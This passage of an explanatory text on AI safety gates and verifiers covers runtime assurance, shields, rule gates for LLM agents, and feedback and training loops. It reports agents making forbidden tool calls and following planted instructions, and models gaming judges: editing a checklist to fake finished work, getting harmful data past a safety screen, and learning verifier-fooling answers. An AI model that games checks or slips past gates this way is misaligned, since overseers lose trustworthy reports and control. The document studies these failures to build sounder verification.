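A system could limit this by calculating the product as it writes and abstaining, without retrying, if the product falls below a set threshold. With a threshold of 1%, no output could become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the generator. In this example, the system would abstain whenever the output started with A.

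## When does a guarantee hold whatever system proposes the actions?

A gate has to approve or reject each action before the system takes it, because a later check can't undo a payment or a car crash. Rejecting an action can also be unsafe. When a language model abstains, its user goes without an answer, but a pilotless aircraft may fly into a mountain if its controller abstains. Systems like the aircraft need a safe fallback as well as a gate.

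### A proposer, a gate and a fallback

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run time assurance, in which a verified mechanism overrides an unverified controller when safety requires it. The unverified controller can be a person, as in this case, or a neural network.

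The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, is the classic version. It combines an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simpler certified baseline controller, and a certified decision module that switches control to the baseline when necessary. Engineers have used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics, according to *S3A* (2012). Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the advanced controller, and that the verification doesn't become harder as that controller grows more complex. They add that run time assurance should increase confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in its main controller.

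The decision module has to switch early enough for the fallback to work. In an example from the same tutorial, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can save it. Suppose a car can brake at no more than 1 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so at a distance of d metres it can still stop in time as long as

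h = 2d − v² ≥ 0.

A Simplex gate would let the advanced controller drive freely and switch to full braking just before h reached zero.

A control-barrier filter uses the same function but intervenes more gradually. It limits how fast h may fall, tightens that limit as h approaches zero, and changes the proposed action as little as possible. Suppose h may fall by at most its current value per second, and the car is moving at 4 m/s. At 20 metres from the wall, the filter allows any acceleration up to 2 m/s². At 10 metres, the car must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, and at 8 metres it must brake fully.

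Checks during operation can sometimes replace verifying the fallback in advance, as *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows. In one case study, F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

### A shield worked by hand

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied this pattern to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They built their shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action.

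Suppose a robot is learning to collect samples from a laboratory and must never fall down the stairs.

| Place | Action | Where the robot may end up | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Wait | Dock | Allows |
| Dock | Leave | Hall | Allows |
| Hall | Return | Dock | Allows |
| Hall | Walk | Laboratory | Allows |
| Hall | Run | Laboratory or ramp | Blocks |
| Laboratory | Return | Hall | Allows |
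| Ramp | Stop or turn | Bottom of the stairs | Has nothing safe to allow |

The bottom of the stairs is the unsafe state. The ramp is a dead end, because a robot there hasn't fallen yet but can no longer avoid it. The designers find the allowed actions as follows:

1. They list every place except the bottom of the stairs.
2. They cross out any place where no action is certain to keep the robot on the list. This removes the ramp.
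3. They repeat the second step until nothing changes. The dock, the hall and the laboratory all stay, because each has an action that leads only to places still on the list.
4. They allow an action only if all its possible results are on the final list.

If a gate blocked only the last step into the stairwell, the robot could still run and end up on the ramp with no safe action left. Suppose running ends on the ramp 1% of the time and the robot picks at random among the three actions in the hall. Without a shield, its chance of falling within 1,000 visits to the hall is 96%. With the shield, it can try the five allowed actions in any order, under any learning method, and it never falls if the table is right. However, because the shield blocks running, the robot never learns whether running would have been worthwhile.

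Alshiekh and colleagues work through a larger example, a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once a valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds and can let in up to 2 litres per second, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. They prove that the shield blocks an action only when some environment consistent with the model could otherwise force a violation.

A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. If it replaces unsafe choices, the learner may never stop making them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

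### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues treat Simplex, shielding and control-barrier filters as special cases of a more general theory. They ask what a gate must guarantee for developers to replace the generator without redoing the safety argument. Their retry example shows that a low error rate for each action isn't enough.

Their solution is to judge the whole set of actions the gate would allow. The gate fixes this set before each decision. An action is bad if executing it could break the safety rule or leave the fallback unable to recover. The gate is setwise sound if the set contains no bad action, and its setwise risk is the probability that the set contains at least one.

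For the worst possible generator, the chance of executing a bad proposal provably equals the setwise risk. The system executes only proposals from the allowed set, so the chance can't exceed that risk. A generator that knows the true state and sees the set reaches this limit by picking a bad action whenever the set contains one. A gate with a setwise risk of 5% therefore can't guarantee a chance below 5% for every generator.

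Under the N × f limit, a gate that checks 50 actions separately needs an error rate of at most 0.1% on each to guarantee a setwise risk of at most 5%. Adding up separate error rates doesn't work for a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. The gate needs a check that covers the whole range at once, as the formula for the car does.

Setwise soundness protects the system only under a no-bypass rule. The system must execute a proposed action if it is in the allowed set and switch to the fallback otherwise. The generator must have no other way to act and no way to add bad actions to the set. Narrowing the set to actions the generator suggested is harmless, but skipping the check whenever the generator reports high confidence creates a bypass.

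An ordinary programming error can let actions bypass a gate even when the gate's rule is correct. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a gate that required user confirmation before an agent carried out blockchain transactions. Some client software sent the value "false" as text, and Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the gate accepted unconfirmed transactions as confirmed.

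The theory also requires a design-time certificate. The certificate is an argument, made before deployment, that the safety rule will hold throughout if every executed proposal is good and the fallback takes over only while all earlier allowed sets have been free of bad actions. It must also cover the fallback and any random disturbances that could defeat the fallback.

With these conditions in place, Wan and colleagues prove that over T steps, for any generator,

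chance of any violation ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η.

Here Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the gate's range of possible states. The term ε_t is the chance that, at step t, the gate allows an action that isn't safe for every state in that range, and η is the chance that the design-time certificate fails.

The bound holds because the rule can be violated only if at least one of these failures happens. If none happens, the true state is in the range at every step, so every allowed action is safe for it. The system then executes either a good proposal or a fallback that the certificate covers, and the rule holds throughout. The chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent.

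The bound doesn't depend on the generator, so it holds even if someone replaces the generator mid-run with one designed to cause harm. A poor generator makes the fallback take over more often, which may make the system useless, but the limit on violations doesn't change.

### What a deterministic gate contributes

Suppose a gate tests actions with random simulations and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of error at each step. Over 10,000 steps, the ε terms add up to 10%. If the gate instead uses a fixed calculation that provably allows only actions safe for every state in the range, every ε is zero. The bound shrinks to Γ + η, and a longer run adds no risk from the gate's decisions.

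In the car example, suppose the sensor measures the wall as between 9 and 11 metres away. The gate uses 9 metres in its calculation, so at 4 m/s it makes the car brake at 0.75 m/s² or more, instead of the 0.5 m/s² required for a known distance of 10 metres. A more precise sensor would allow gentler braking, but the car is safe with either sensor as long as the true distance is within the measured range.

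The ε terms vanish only if the designers have proved that the calculation never allows an action outside the safe set. Determinism alone doesn't establish this, because a neural network with fixed weights can give the same answer every time and still be wrong.

The remaining statistical risk, Γ, is easy to underestimate. If a gate estimates 13 independent quantities, each with a 95% confidence interval, all 13 intervals are right only 51% of the time. The estimate also has to hold throughout the run, whatever the generator does. Wan and colleagues warn that conformal calibration on one system's behaviour doesn't by itself guarantee this, because a new generator may lead to situations missing from the calibration data.

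### When the sensors cannot tell two situations apart

Even a perfect calculation can't make up for missing information. Suppose a warehouse robot's camera can't distinguish an open doorway from one closed by a clean glass door. Driving ahead at full speed is safe in one case and dangerous in the other. Wan and colleagues prove that for any gate

risk + lost usefulness + distinguishability ≥ 1.

Risk is the chance that the gate's allowed set contains a bad action when the door is glass. Lost usefulness is the chance that the gate blocks driving ahead when the doorway is open. Distinguishability is the total variation distance between the gate's observations in the two situations, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any observable event. It is 0 if the situations look identical to the gate and 1 if its observations always distinguish them.

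If the distinguishability between open doorways and glass doors is 0.2, a gate that allows driving through open doorways 90% of the time must also allow driving into glass doors at least 70% of the time. To allow 90% of the safe drives but only 1% of the drives into glass doors, the gate would need a distinguishability of at least 0.89. Taking more pictures with the same camera doesn't help if the two situations look identical from every angle.

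There are three ways to handle this. The designers can exclude the dangerous situation, for instance by removing all glass doors from the warehouse. The gate can allow only actions that are safe in both situations, such as moving forward so slowly that touching glass does no harm. Or the robot can switch to its fallback and stop. Designers could also fit an ultrasonic sensor, which would make the two situations easier to tell apart. Wan and colleagues note that designers who accept a limited risk have further options.

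### Which rules can a gate enforce on a language-model agent?

Giving an agent the policy reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forbidden tool calls in over 98% of the threat scenarios when it hadn't seen the policy, and in 13–15% when it had. A separate model trained as a guard reduced this to about 8%.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce exactly. A gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers, because it can calculate the new total before allowing each one. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't determine whether the confirmation will come when the agent proposes the payment, and blocking the payment would also block agents that would have complied.

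Some rules depend on meaning, such as a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved addresses. Enforcing them requires a judge, which can make mistakes. For any given judge, designers can reduce missed violations only so far before they must block more legitimate actions. Ray also shows that recordings of an agent running without a gate may not predict how it behaves with one, because each blocked action changes what the agent tries next.

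### Two systems that meet the conditions only in part

In Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule stops a household robot from pouring a liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks, so the result is little evidence of how well the rules would handle hazards they hadn't thought of. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot's rules, they caught only 71% of the risky cases.

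Whether AgentSpec satisfies the no-bypass rule depends on the response the user chooses. Stopping the agent satisfies it. Another option asks the agent's own model to examine the problem and choose a corrected action. This satisfies the rule only if the gate also checks the new action, because otherwise the generator makes the final decision.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) add formal proof in *VeriGuard*. A language model turns a safety request into a policy function and a set of formal constraints, and a program verifier proves that the function meets the constraints. They tested the system on agents facing malicious instructions and other attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the share of successful attacks fell from 51.9% to 0%, and task success rose from 42.1% to 63.3%. The drop to 0% can't be attributed to formal proof alone, because a language model that judged compliance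 directly also stopped every attack, though with only 40.2% task success.

The proof also doesn't cover the whole gate, because during operation another language model reads text that includes the agent's output and fills in the inputs to the policy function. In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, this step turns the name "Dona Jhonson" into dona@example.com, an address that the text doesn't contain. The function could then approve the wrong recipient even though it applied the policy correctly. The ε terms aren't zero, and the generator can influence them through what it writes.

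VeriGuard's tests also show that attacks can succeed when the agent can bypass the check. When the system only warned the agent about a violation and asked it to make a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Blocking the suspicious tool call as well brought this back to zero.

### A deterministic gate with missing rules

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closer to meeting the conditions. A language model translates a written policy into simple rules before deployment, and a deterministic gate then checks every tool call without using a language model. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get a payment approved by claiming that the user agreed to it.

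The translated rules need checking before use. One draft rule required customers to be authenticated before any action, including the lookups that authenticate them, so no conversation could have succeeded. In an experiment without any checks on the rules, 8 of 14 airline rules could never have worked as intended.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. They used a separate, hand-written set of rules to measure violations among the calls that changed bookings or orders.

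| Task and agent | Calls that broke the rules, without → with gate | State-changing calls made | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% → 2.6% | 353 → 116 | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Retail, Gemma 4 26B | 30.8% → 6.9% | 611 → 582 | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Airline, Llama 3.3 70B | 86.9% → 7.1% | 413 → 28 | 22.8% → 46.8% |

Many of the airline violations were changes that agents made without the user's required confirmation. Gemma's violation rate without the gate is 66.3%, or 36.8% if one confirmation may cover several announced changes. The gated airline agents changed far fewer bookings but completed more tasks, because forbidden changes leave the booking records wrong, which the benchmark counts as failure. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that simple checks can raise task success by blocking such changes.

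The same ten airline rules worked for both agents, which is the kind of reuse that Wan and colleagues' theory is meant to allow. But the remaining violation rates aren't setwise risks. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke two policy clauses that the gate had no rules for. When a missing clause forbids an available action, the allowed set still includes that action, and the worst possible generator would choose it every time. The measured 6.9% reflects how often this agent chose such actions.

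A banking test shows the same dependence on the generator. Attackers planted instructions in the text that the agents read. The gate blocked every attempted payment to an attacker's account, but it allowed payments to anyone in the paying account's transaction history. Under the same rules, the planted instructions led to such payments in 2.8% of cases with Gemma and 7.9% with Llama.

Refusing a call is usually a safe fallback for office software, since nothing happens, but it can make an agent useless. In tests in a simulated Slack workspace, ordinary tasks often required the agent to contact people or open links it had found in messages. The facts the gate checked didn't separate this from obeying a planted instruction, so, as with the glass door, the gate could reduce the risk only by making the agent less useful. The final rules cut successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but they also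 cut success on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. A version with one weaker rule kept success on ordinary tasks at 57.1% and let 14.3% of attacks through. Asking the user to approve each new recipient or link would supply some of the missing information, but it would also mean more interruptions.

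## Does revising rejected candidates weaken the check?

In iterative refinement, the generator revises a rejected candidate using the verifier's feedback. This can take far fewer attempts than rejection sampling, but it also lets the generator adapt to the verifier, including its mistakes.

### A program repaired by counterexamples

Counterexample-guided synthesis, the classic form of iterative refinement, is older than today's language models. When the verifier rejects a program, it returns an input on which the program fails. The generator then has to propose a program that handles that input and all the earlier ones correctly.

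In *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, Alur, Bodik and colleagues use this method to find a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The specification requires the output to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The generator tries expressions in order of size. The verifier is a solver that checks the specification for every possible pair of whole numbers.

| Round | Proposed program | Input that refutes it | Program's output | Correct output |
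|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x = 0, y = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | y | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | y if x ≤ y, otherwise x | None | – | – |

The generator went through about 200 expressions but sent only these five to the solver, because it first tried each expression on the inputs it had collected.

The fifth program is correct for all whole numbers, including those the generator was never given. It would still be correct if the generator had taken a thousand rounds or had been given full details of how the solver works. A sound verifier never passes a bad candidate, so feedback can't help the generator produce one that passes.

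Now suppose the verifier is a test suite containing only the first three inputs in the table. It rejects x, y and 1, then accepts x + y, which is wrong whenever neither number is zero. The feedback helped the generator fit the tests instead of the specification.

A few counterexamples are often enough to find the right program. The University of Washington course notes *Theory* describe a program template with 243 possible completions, where two counterexamples led the generator to the right one. In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2012) reports that a synthesizer found more than 1,024 constants in an encryption program after analysing only 600 candidates. He notes that some tasks would force the loop to try every possible input. His tool checks inputs only up to a chosen size, so its guarantee doesn't cover larger inputs, however many rounds it runs.

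### Language models in the loop

A language model can also act as the generator. In FORGE, a system built by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 writes robot control software in Java. FORGE translates the Java into formal models and checks them with three verification tools. When a check fails, it turns the failure into instructions for the next revision.

The researchers tested FORGE on a ground robot, an underwater vehicle's safety controller and a chemical-detecting robot. None of 30 single attempts passed all the checks. With feedback, all 15 runs passed within two or three rounds. In another 15 runs, the model received errors from compiling and translating the code but no results from the verification tools, and the final code in every run failed at least one tool.

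Feedback worked better than resampling here, since all ten fresh attempts at each program had failed. But not every failed attempt contained a dangerous fault. All ten attempts at the chemical detector failed to compile, and all ten at the ground robot used a name that clashed with a reserved word.

The experiment also shows how a loop can end too early. FORGE originally generated some trivially true statements for the tools to prove, so a program could pass even though the tools had proved nothing about it. The researchers replaced these statements and added a check for any that remained.

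The verification tools check the formal models, and Wei and colleagues haven't proved that the models are equivalent to the Java code. If the translation doesn't reproduce a fault in the code, the model can pass while the program still has the fault. The translation is therefore part of the trusted base.

The amount of detail in the feedback matters. In *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) argue that a bare pass or fail gives a language model little help in repairing a proof. They trained a model to write a counterexample and an explanation along with each repaired proof. *ExVerus* (2026) also uses counterexamples to repair proofs about programs. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) found that counterexamples substantially improved language models' ability to infer text patterns from examples.

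With a fallible verifier, however, detailed feedback can weaken the guarantee, and we can calculate by how much.

### What an extra bit of feedback costs

Suppose developers choose a hidden test at random, and any bad candidate fixed beforehand would pass it with probability at most f. The system allows ten attempts and stops as soon as it accepts a candidate.

If the verifier's only feedback is "rejected", we could list in advance every candidate the generator would submit: its first, the one it would submit if that were rejected, and so on. The list contains ten candidates, so by the N × f limit, the risk of releasing a bad output is at most 10f.

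Now suppose each rejection comes with one extra bit of information, such as whether the answer was too high or too low. The generator can prepare two different second candidates, one for each message. It can prepare four third candidates, eight fourth ones and so on, up to 512 tenth ones. The plan now contains

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

candidates. The generator still submits only ten, but the hidden test influences which ten. The bad output could be any of the 1,023, so the limit on the risk rises to 1,023f. If the generator makes random choices, the same argument applies to each way those choices could turn out.

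A guessing game reaches both limits. Suppose the hidden test accepts only one number, chosen at random from 1 to 1,023, and a bad program prints a guess, so f is 1/1,023. With bare rejections, the generator finds the number within ten guesses about 1% of the time. If the verifier also reports whether each guess is too high or too low, the generator can start at 512 and halve the remaining range each time, which always finds the number within ten guesses.

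The table shows how many candidates the plan can contain, which is the number to multiply by f.

| Attempts | Only "rejected" | One extra bit | A score from 0 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 10,101 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | About 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | 20 | About 1 million | About 10³⁸ |

These are upper limits, and a generator that ignores the feedback stays within the limits in the first column. But for the assurance to hold for any generator, developers have to assume that the generator makes the best possible use of the feedback.

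Developers can offset the risk added by feedback by putting more inputs in the hidden test. Suppose the test consists of 100 random inputs, and a program counts as bad if it fails on at least 10% of all inputs. Then f is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0027%. Over ten attempts with bare rejections, the risk of accepting a bad program is at most 0.027%. One extra bit of feedback per rejection raises this limit to 2.7%, and adding 44 inputs to the test lowers it to 0.027% again.

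In this example, each doubling of the plan requires about seven more test inputs. For a fault that affects only one input in a million, each doubling would require about 700,000 more.

### Reusing hidden data

Data analysts have a similar problem because they often reuse their holdout set, the data they keep back to test their conclusions, after seeing earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of the counting argument. If the earlier feedback could have taken M different forms, the chance that the next result is misleading is at most M times the limit for an analysis chosen in advance.

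They demonstrated the danger with random data. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the holdout set, and combined them into one model. The model's accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%.

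Their remedy, Thresholdout, controls access to the holdout set:

1. The analyst asks how accurate a model is.
2. Thresholdout compares the model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the holdout set.
3. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which the analyst could already calculate.
4. If they differ, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

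Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in this experiment, although with weaker settings than the proof requires. It works because most of its answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout set. A simpler method from the same paper answers only yes-or-no questions and stops after a set number of failures. This limit reduces the number of possible sequences of answers before the hundredth question from 2⁹⁹ to about 5,000 if the method stops after two failures.

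*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies the same idea to machine-learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A participant who knows nothing about the problem can raise their score by submitting random yes-or-no answers many times, keeping the submissions that score above 50%, and taking a majority vote among those for each answer. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 submissions, the majority vote should score about 61% on the leaderboard, while its accuracy on new data stays at 50%.

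The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.01 and scores between 0 and 1, a participant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions they make.

Raising the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 can make the error of an ordinary leaderboard ten times as large. The limit Blum and Hardt prove on the Ladder's error rises by only about a quarter. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as the original. The restriction therefore did little harm, although that competition had little overfitting to prevent.

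Using several accounts weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound for the Ladder in which the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. AI agents that share notes about their rejections could have the same advantage.

### When revision games the judge

The verifier may be an AI judge with no hidden test data. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of the model scored each version and suggested changes. Human annotators graded the essays separately, using the same criteria.

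The judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which stalled and then fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, though the model's weights never changed. Grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the humans, but human ratings of the essays' depth, detail and style levelled off or declined.

Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. When the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Both models are now old, and the sample of 23 essays is small.

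*Honesty to Subterfuge*, by McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), found that stronger models cheated more often when they could revise using feedback. In one task, a model could get a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. gpt-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts, but it did in 2% of runs when it could see its earlier rewards and reflect on how to improve them. For the most affected of the stronger models, the same change raised the share from almost zero to 97%.

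The two studies' results may differ because they measure different failures. A stronger model may share fewer misjudgements with its judge but be better at finding a deliberate shortcut. The checklist task is also artificial, because no honest strategy could earn a high reward.

McKee-Reid and colleagues' result shows why the earlier limit on rare harms, N × h, doesn't cover refinement. By the rule for clean audits, 10,000 attempts without cheating put the cheating rate below about 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would include cheating at most 0.3% of the time. Feedback made cheating much more common than that. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that, in a stress test, a model given enough attempts got harmful training data past a safety screen.

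### Self-correction without outside feedback

A model can also review its own answer without any test results, proof errors or other outside information. Whether this helps depends on how often it fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. If a share p of its answers are right, and it fixes a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share w of the right ones, the new accuracy is

p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c.

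Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and revision fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy falls to 76%, even though revision is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At the same fix rate, the more accurate a model is, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before revision lowers its accuracy.

Pan and colleagues cite several papers from 2023 and 2024 that found models had limited ability to improve their reasoning and plans by critiquing themselves. Those findings may not hold for current models. Self-correction should work best when checking is easy, as when a model multiplies two proposed factors together, and worst when the model's check repeats the misunderstanding that caused the error.

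FORGE's runs without verification results don't settle the question for newer models. They show that compiling the code wasn't enough, but the loop stopped as soon as the code compiled and translated, so nothing prompted the model to keep looking for faults.

Self-correction changes what the generator submits but does not strengthen the guarantee. A bad self-correction only wastes time or leads to abstention if a sound verifier checks the final answer. But if the final check is the model's own approval, any wrong answer it approves reaches the user.

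### Keeping a check in reserve

Developers can combine detailed feedback with a hidden final test. During revision, the generator can receive every detail of one set of tests, including the inputs that its program got wrong. After revision ends, the system runs a separate hidden test on the final candidate. If the earlier rounds revealed nothing about that test, the chance that it accepts a bad candidate is at most f, regardless of the number of rounds.

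If the candidate fails the hidden test, the safest response is to abstain. Developers can allow a few more attempts, but the verifier should report only "rejected", and each attempt raises the risk limit by f. If developers want to show the generator why it failed, they should move the hidden tests they reveal into the visible set and draw new hidden ones.

The cap should count all attempts that share a memory. If an agent keeps notes between requests, a thousand requests with three attempts each could amount to 3,000 attempts against the same hidden tests. The pattern of acceptances and rejections then also reveals information about the tests, as it does on a leaderboard. Feedback also reaches the agent when engineers adjust its prompt after each failed test.

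If the final check is an AI judge, it should see only the finished output, not the conversation that produced it. Even then, a fresh copy of the judge misses the same kinds of errors every time, so its error rate on first drafts may understate its error rate on revised candidates. Developers therefore need to measure how often it accepts bad candidates that have been through the full revision process.

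## What happens when the generator is trained on the verifier's verdicts?

Developers can use the verifier's verdicts to train the generator as well as to revise individual candidates. Training changes the generator itself, so it affects every candidate written afterwards. It usually makes the generator better at the task, but if the verifier is unsound, training can also make the generator's remaining mistakes harder for that verifier to catch.

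### Two ways to train on verdicts

The simpler way to train on verdicts is to fine-tune on accepted samples, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model writes many answers, the verifier discards those that fail, and developers train the model to imitate the rest. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), from 2022, does this with worked solutions that reach the right final answer, then repeats the cycle with the improved model. If the model fails a problem, it is given the answer and generates reasoning that leads to it. ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), from 2023, draws a large batch of outputs and fine-tunes on those above a score threshold, which it raises from one pass to the next.

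The other way is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The system subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
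4. Training makes answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely.

If two of the eight answers pass, each gets +1.73 and the other six get −0.58 each. If only one passes, it gets +2.65. On a question too hard for the model, that one answer may be a wrong one that the verifier accepted, and training then strongly reinforces it.

### Why the old error rate stops applying

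Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, and 200 are correct. The tests accept all the correct programs and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so the false-acceptance rate, f, is 5%. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the probability of every program that passes relative to every program that fails.

| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong but passes | Wrong and fails | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 76% | 5% |
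| 1 | 32% | 6% | 61% | 10% |
| 5 | 76% | 15% | 9% | 63% |
| 10 | 83% | 17% | 0.3% | 98% |

Ten rounds of training raise the share of correct programs from 20% to 83%, but nearly every wrong program the model still writes is one that the tests miss. A developer who assumed that f was still 5% would expect about 1% of accepted programs to be wrong. The true share is one in six, the same as before training. Training has already removed the mistakes that the tests can catch, so running them on the finished model's programs catches almost no errors.

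If the tests instead accepted 5% of wrong programs at random, training couldn't favour any particular kind of wrong program, so f would stay at 5% and the tests would still catch 95% of the remaining mistakes. If the verifier is sound, f is zero before training and stays at zero, because no wrong program earns a reward.

### When wrong answers take over

In the table, the ratio of right to wrong programs among those that pass stays fixed at five to one. Reinforcement learning can change this ratio too. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it changes for the worse. They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer, and they track q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In an idealised version of RLVR, q grows exactly when

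(H − G) · (G − N) + q × |H − G|² > 0.

G, H and N are directions in which training could move the model's parameters. G is the direction that most increases the log probability of right answers, H does the same for wrong answers that pass the verifier, and N for answers that fail.

The first term is positive when the changes that favour right answers over failing ones also favour wrong but passing answers over right ones. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so an increase in wrong but passing answers can lead to further increases.

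In the simplest case, a model has three possible outputs, one of each kind, and training can adjust each one separately. The first term is then −1 and |H − G|² is 2, so q grows only if it is above one half. In real models, answers share parameters, so the threshold can differ. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, accuracy rose throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when q started at 50%. The reward rose in all three cases.

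Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the verdicts alone. Two tasks can have the same verifier but differ in which of the accepted answers are right. Training proceeds identically on both, so no monitor that relies only on the training record can tell them apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on that record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also losing right ones. A person who understands the task could spot the wrong answers by reading them, but would be using information that the verifier doesn't have.

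### A verifier that checks only the last two digits

To test the theory on a language model, Moya and colleagues used a task in which the model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits. For example, if the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. The verifier checks only the last pair, which is 21 in this example. Every prompt contains a hint that has the right last pair but at least one mistake in the first ten digits, so copying the hint always produces a wrong answer that passes.

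The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and answers that fail, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. Over those rounds, the share of answers that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were right fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. These figures imply that f, the share of wrong answers that pass, rose from 56% to 99%. Because fine-tuning had taught the model to copy the hint, the experiment shows that training can amplify a shortcut the model has already learned, but not how often a model would discover one by itself.

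Audits reversed the decline in a second set of runs, where the system checked whether accepted answers were really right and adjusted each training step to make the wrong ones less likely. The adjustment was designed to keep the overall acceptance rate unchanged, so that any probability taken from wrong answers would go to right ones. The model was right 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% of the time when a random quarter were audited, about 72 answers per run. A simpler correction that ignored the acceptance rate did about as well by the end, so most of the benefit evidently came from the audits. However, the audits were always correct, and each accepted answer was equally likely to be selected. In a separate simulation where the audits always covered the same small part of the possible answers, wrong answers remained common.

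### The pattern of errors matters more than the rate

Gupta and Joshi, whose review supplied many of the error rates given earlier, reach a similar conclusion about training. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but errors that the model can learn to trigger can ruin it, even if they are rare at first.

If the verifier's errors are random, the average reward is t for a right answer and f for a wrong one, where t and f are the chances that the verifier accepts each. The model learns from the difference, t − f. When 40% of the rewards are flipped, t is 0.6 and f is 0.4, so the difference is 0.2. At 50%, the difference is zero and learning should stop. Beyond that, the model should get worse.

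The table gives some of the results that Gupta and Joshi collected.

| Verifier's error | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Rewards flipped on 40% of questions | 72.0% right on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips |
| Wrong answers rewarded for the word "python" | 0.6% right, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier |
| Wrong answers rewarded for opening with "Certainly" | Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% |
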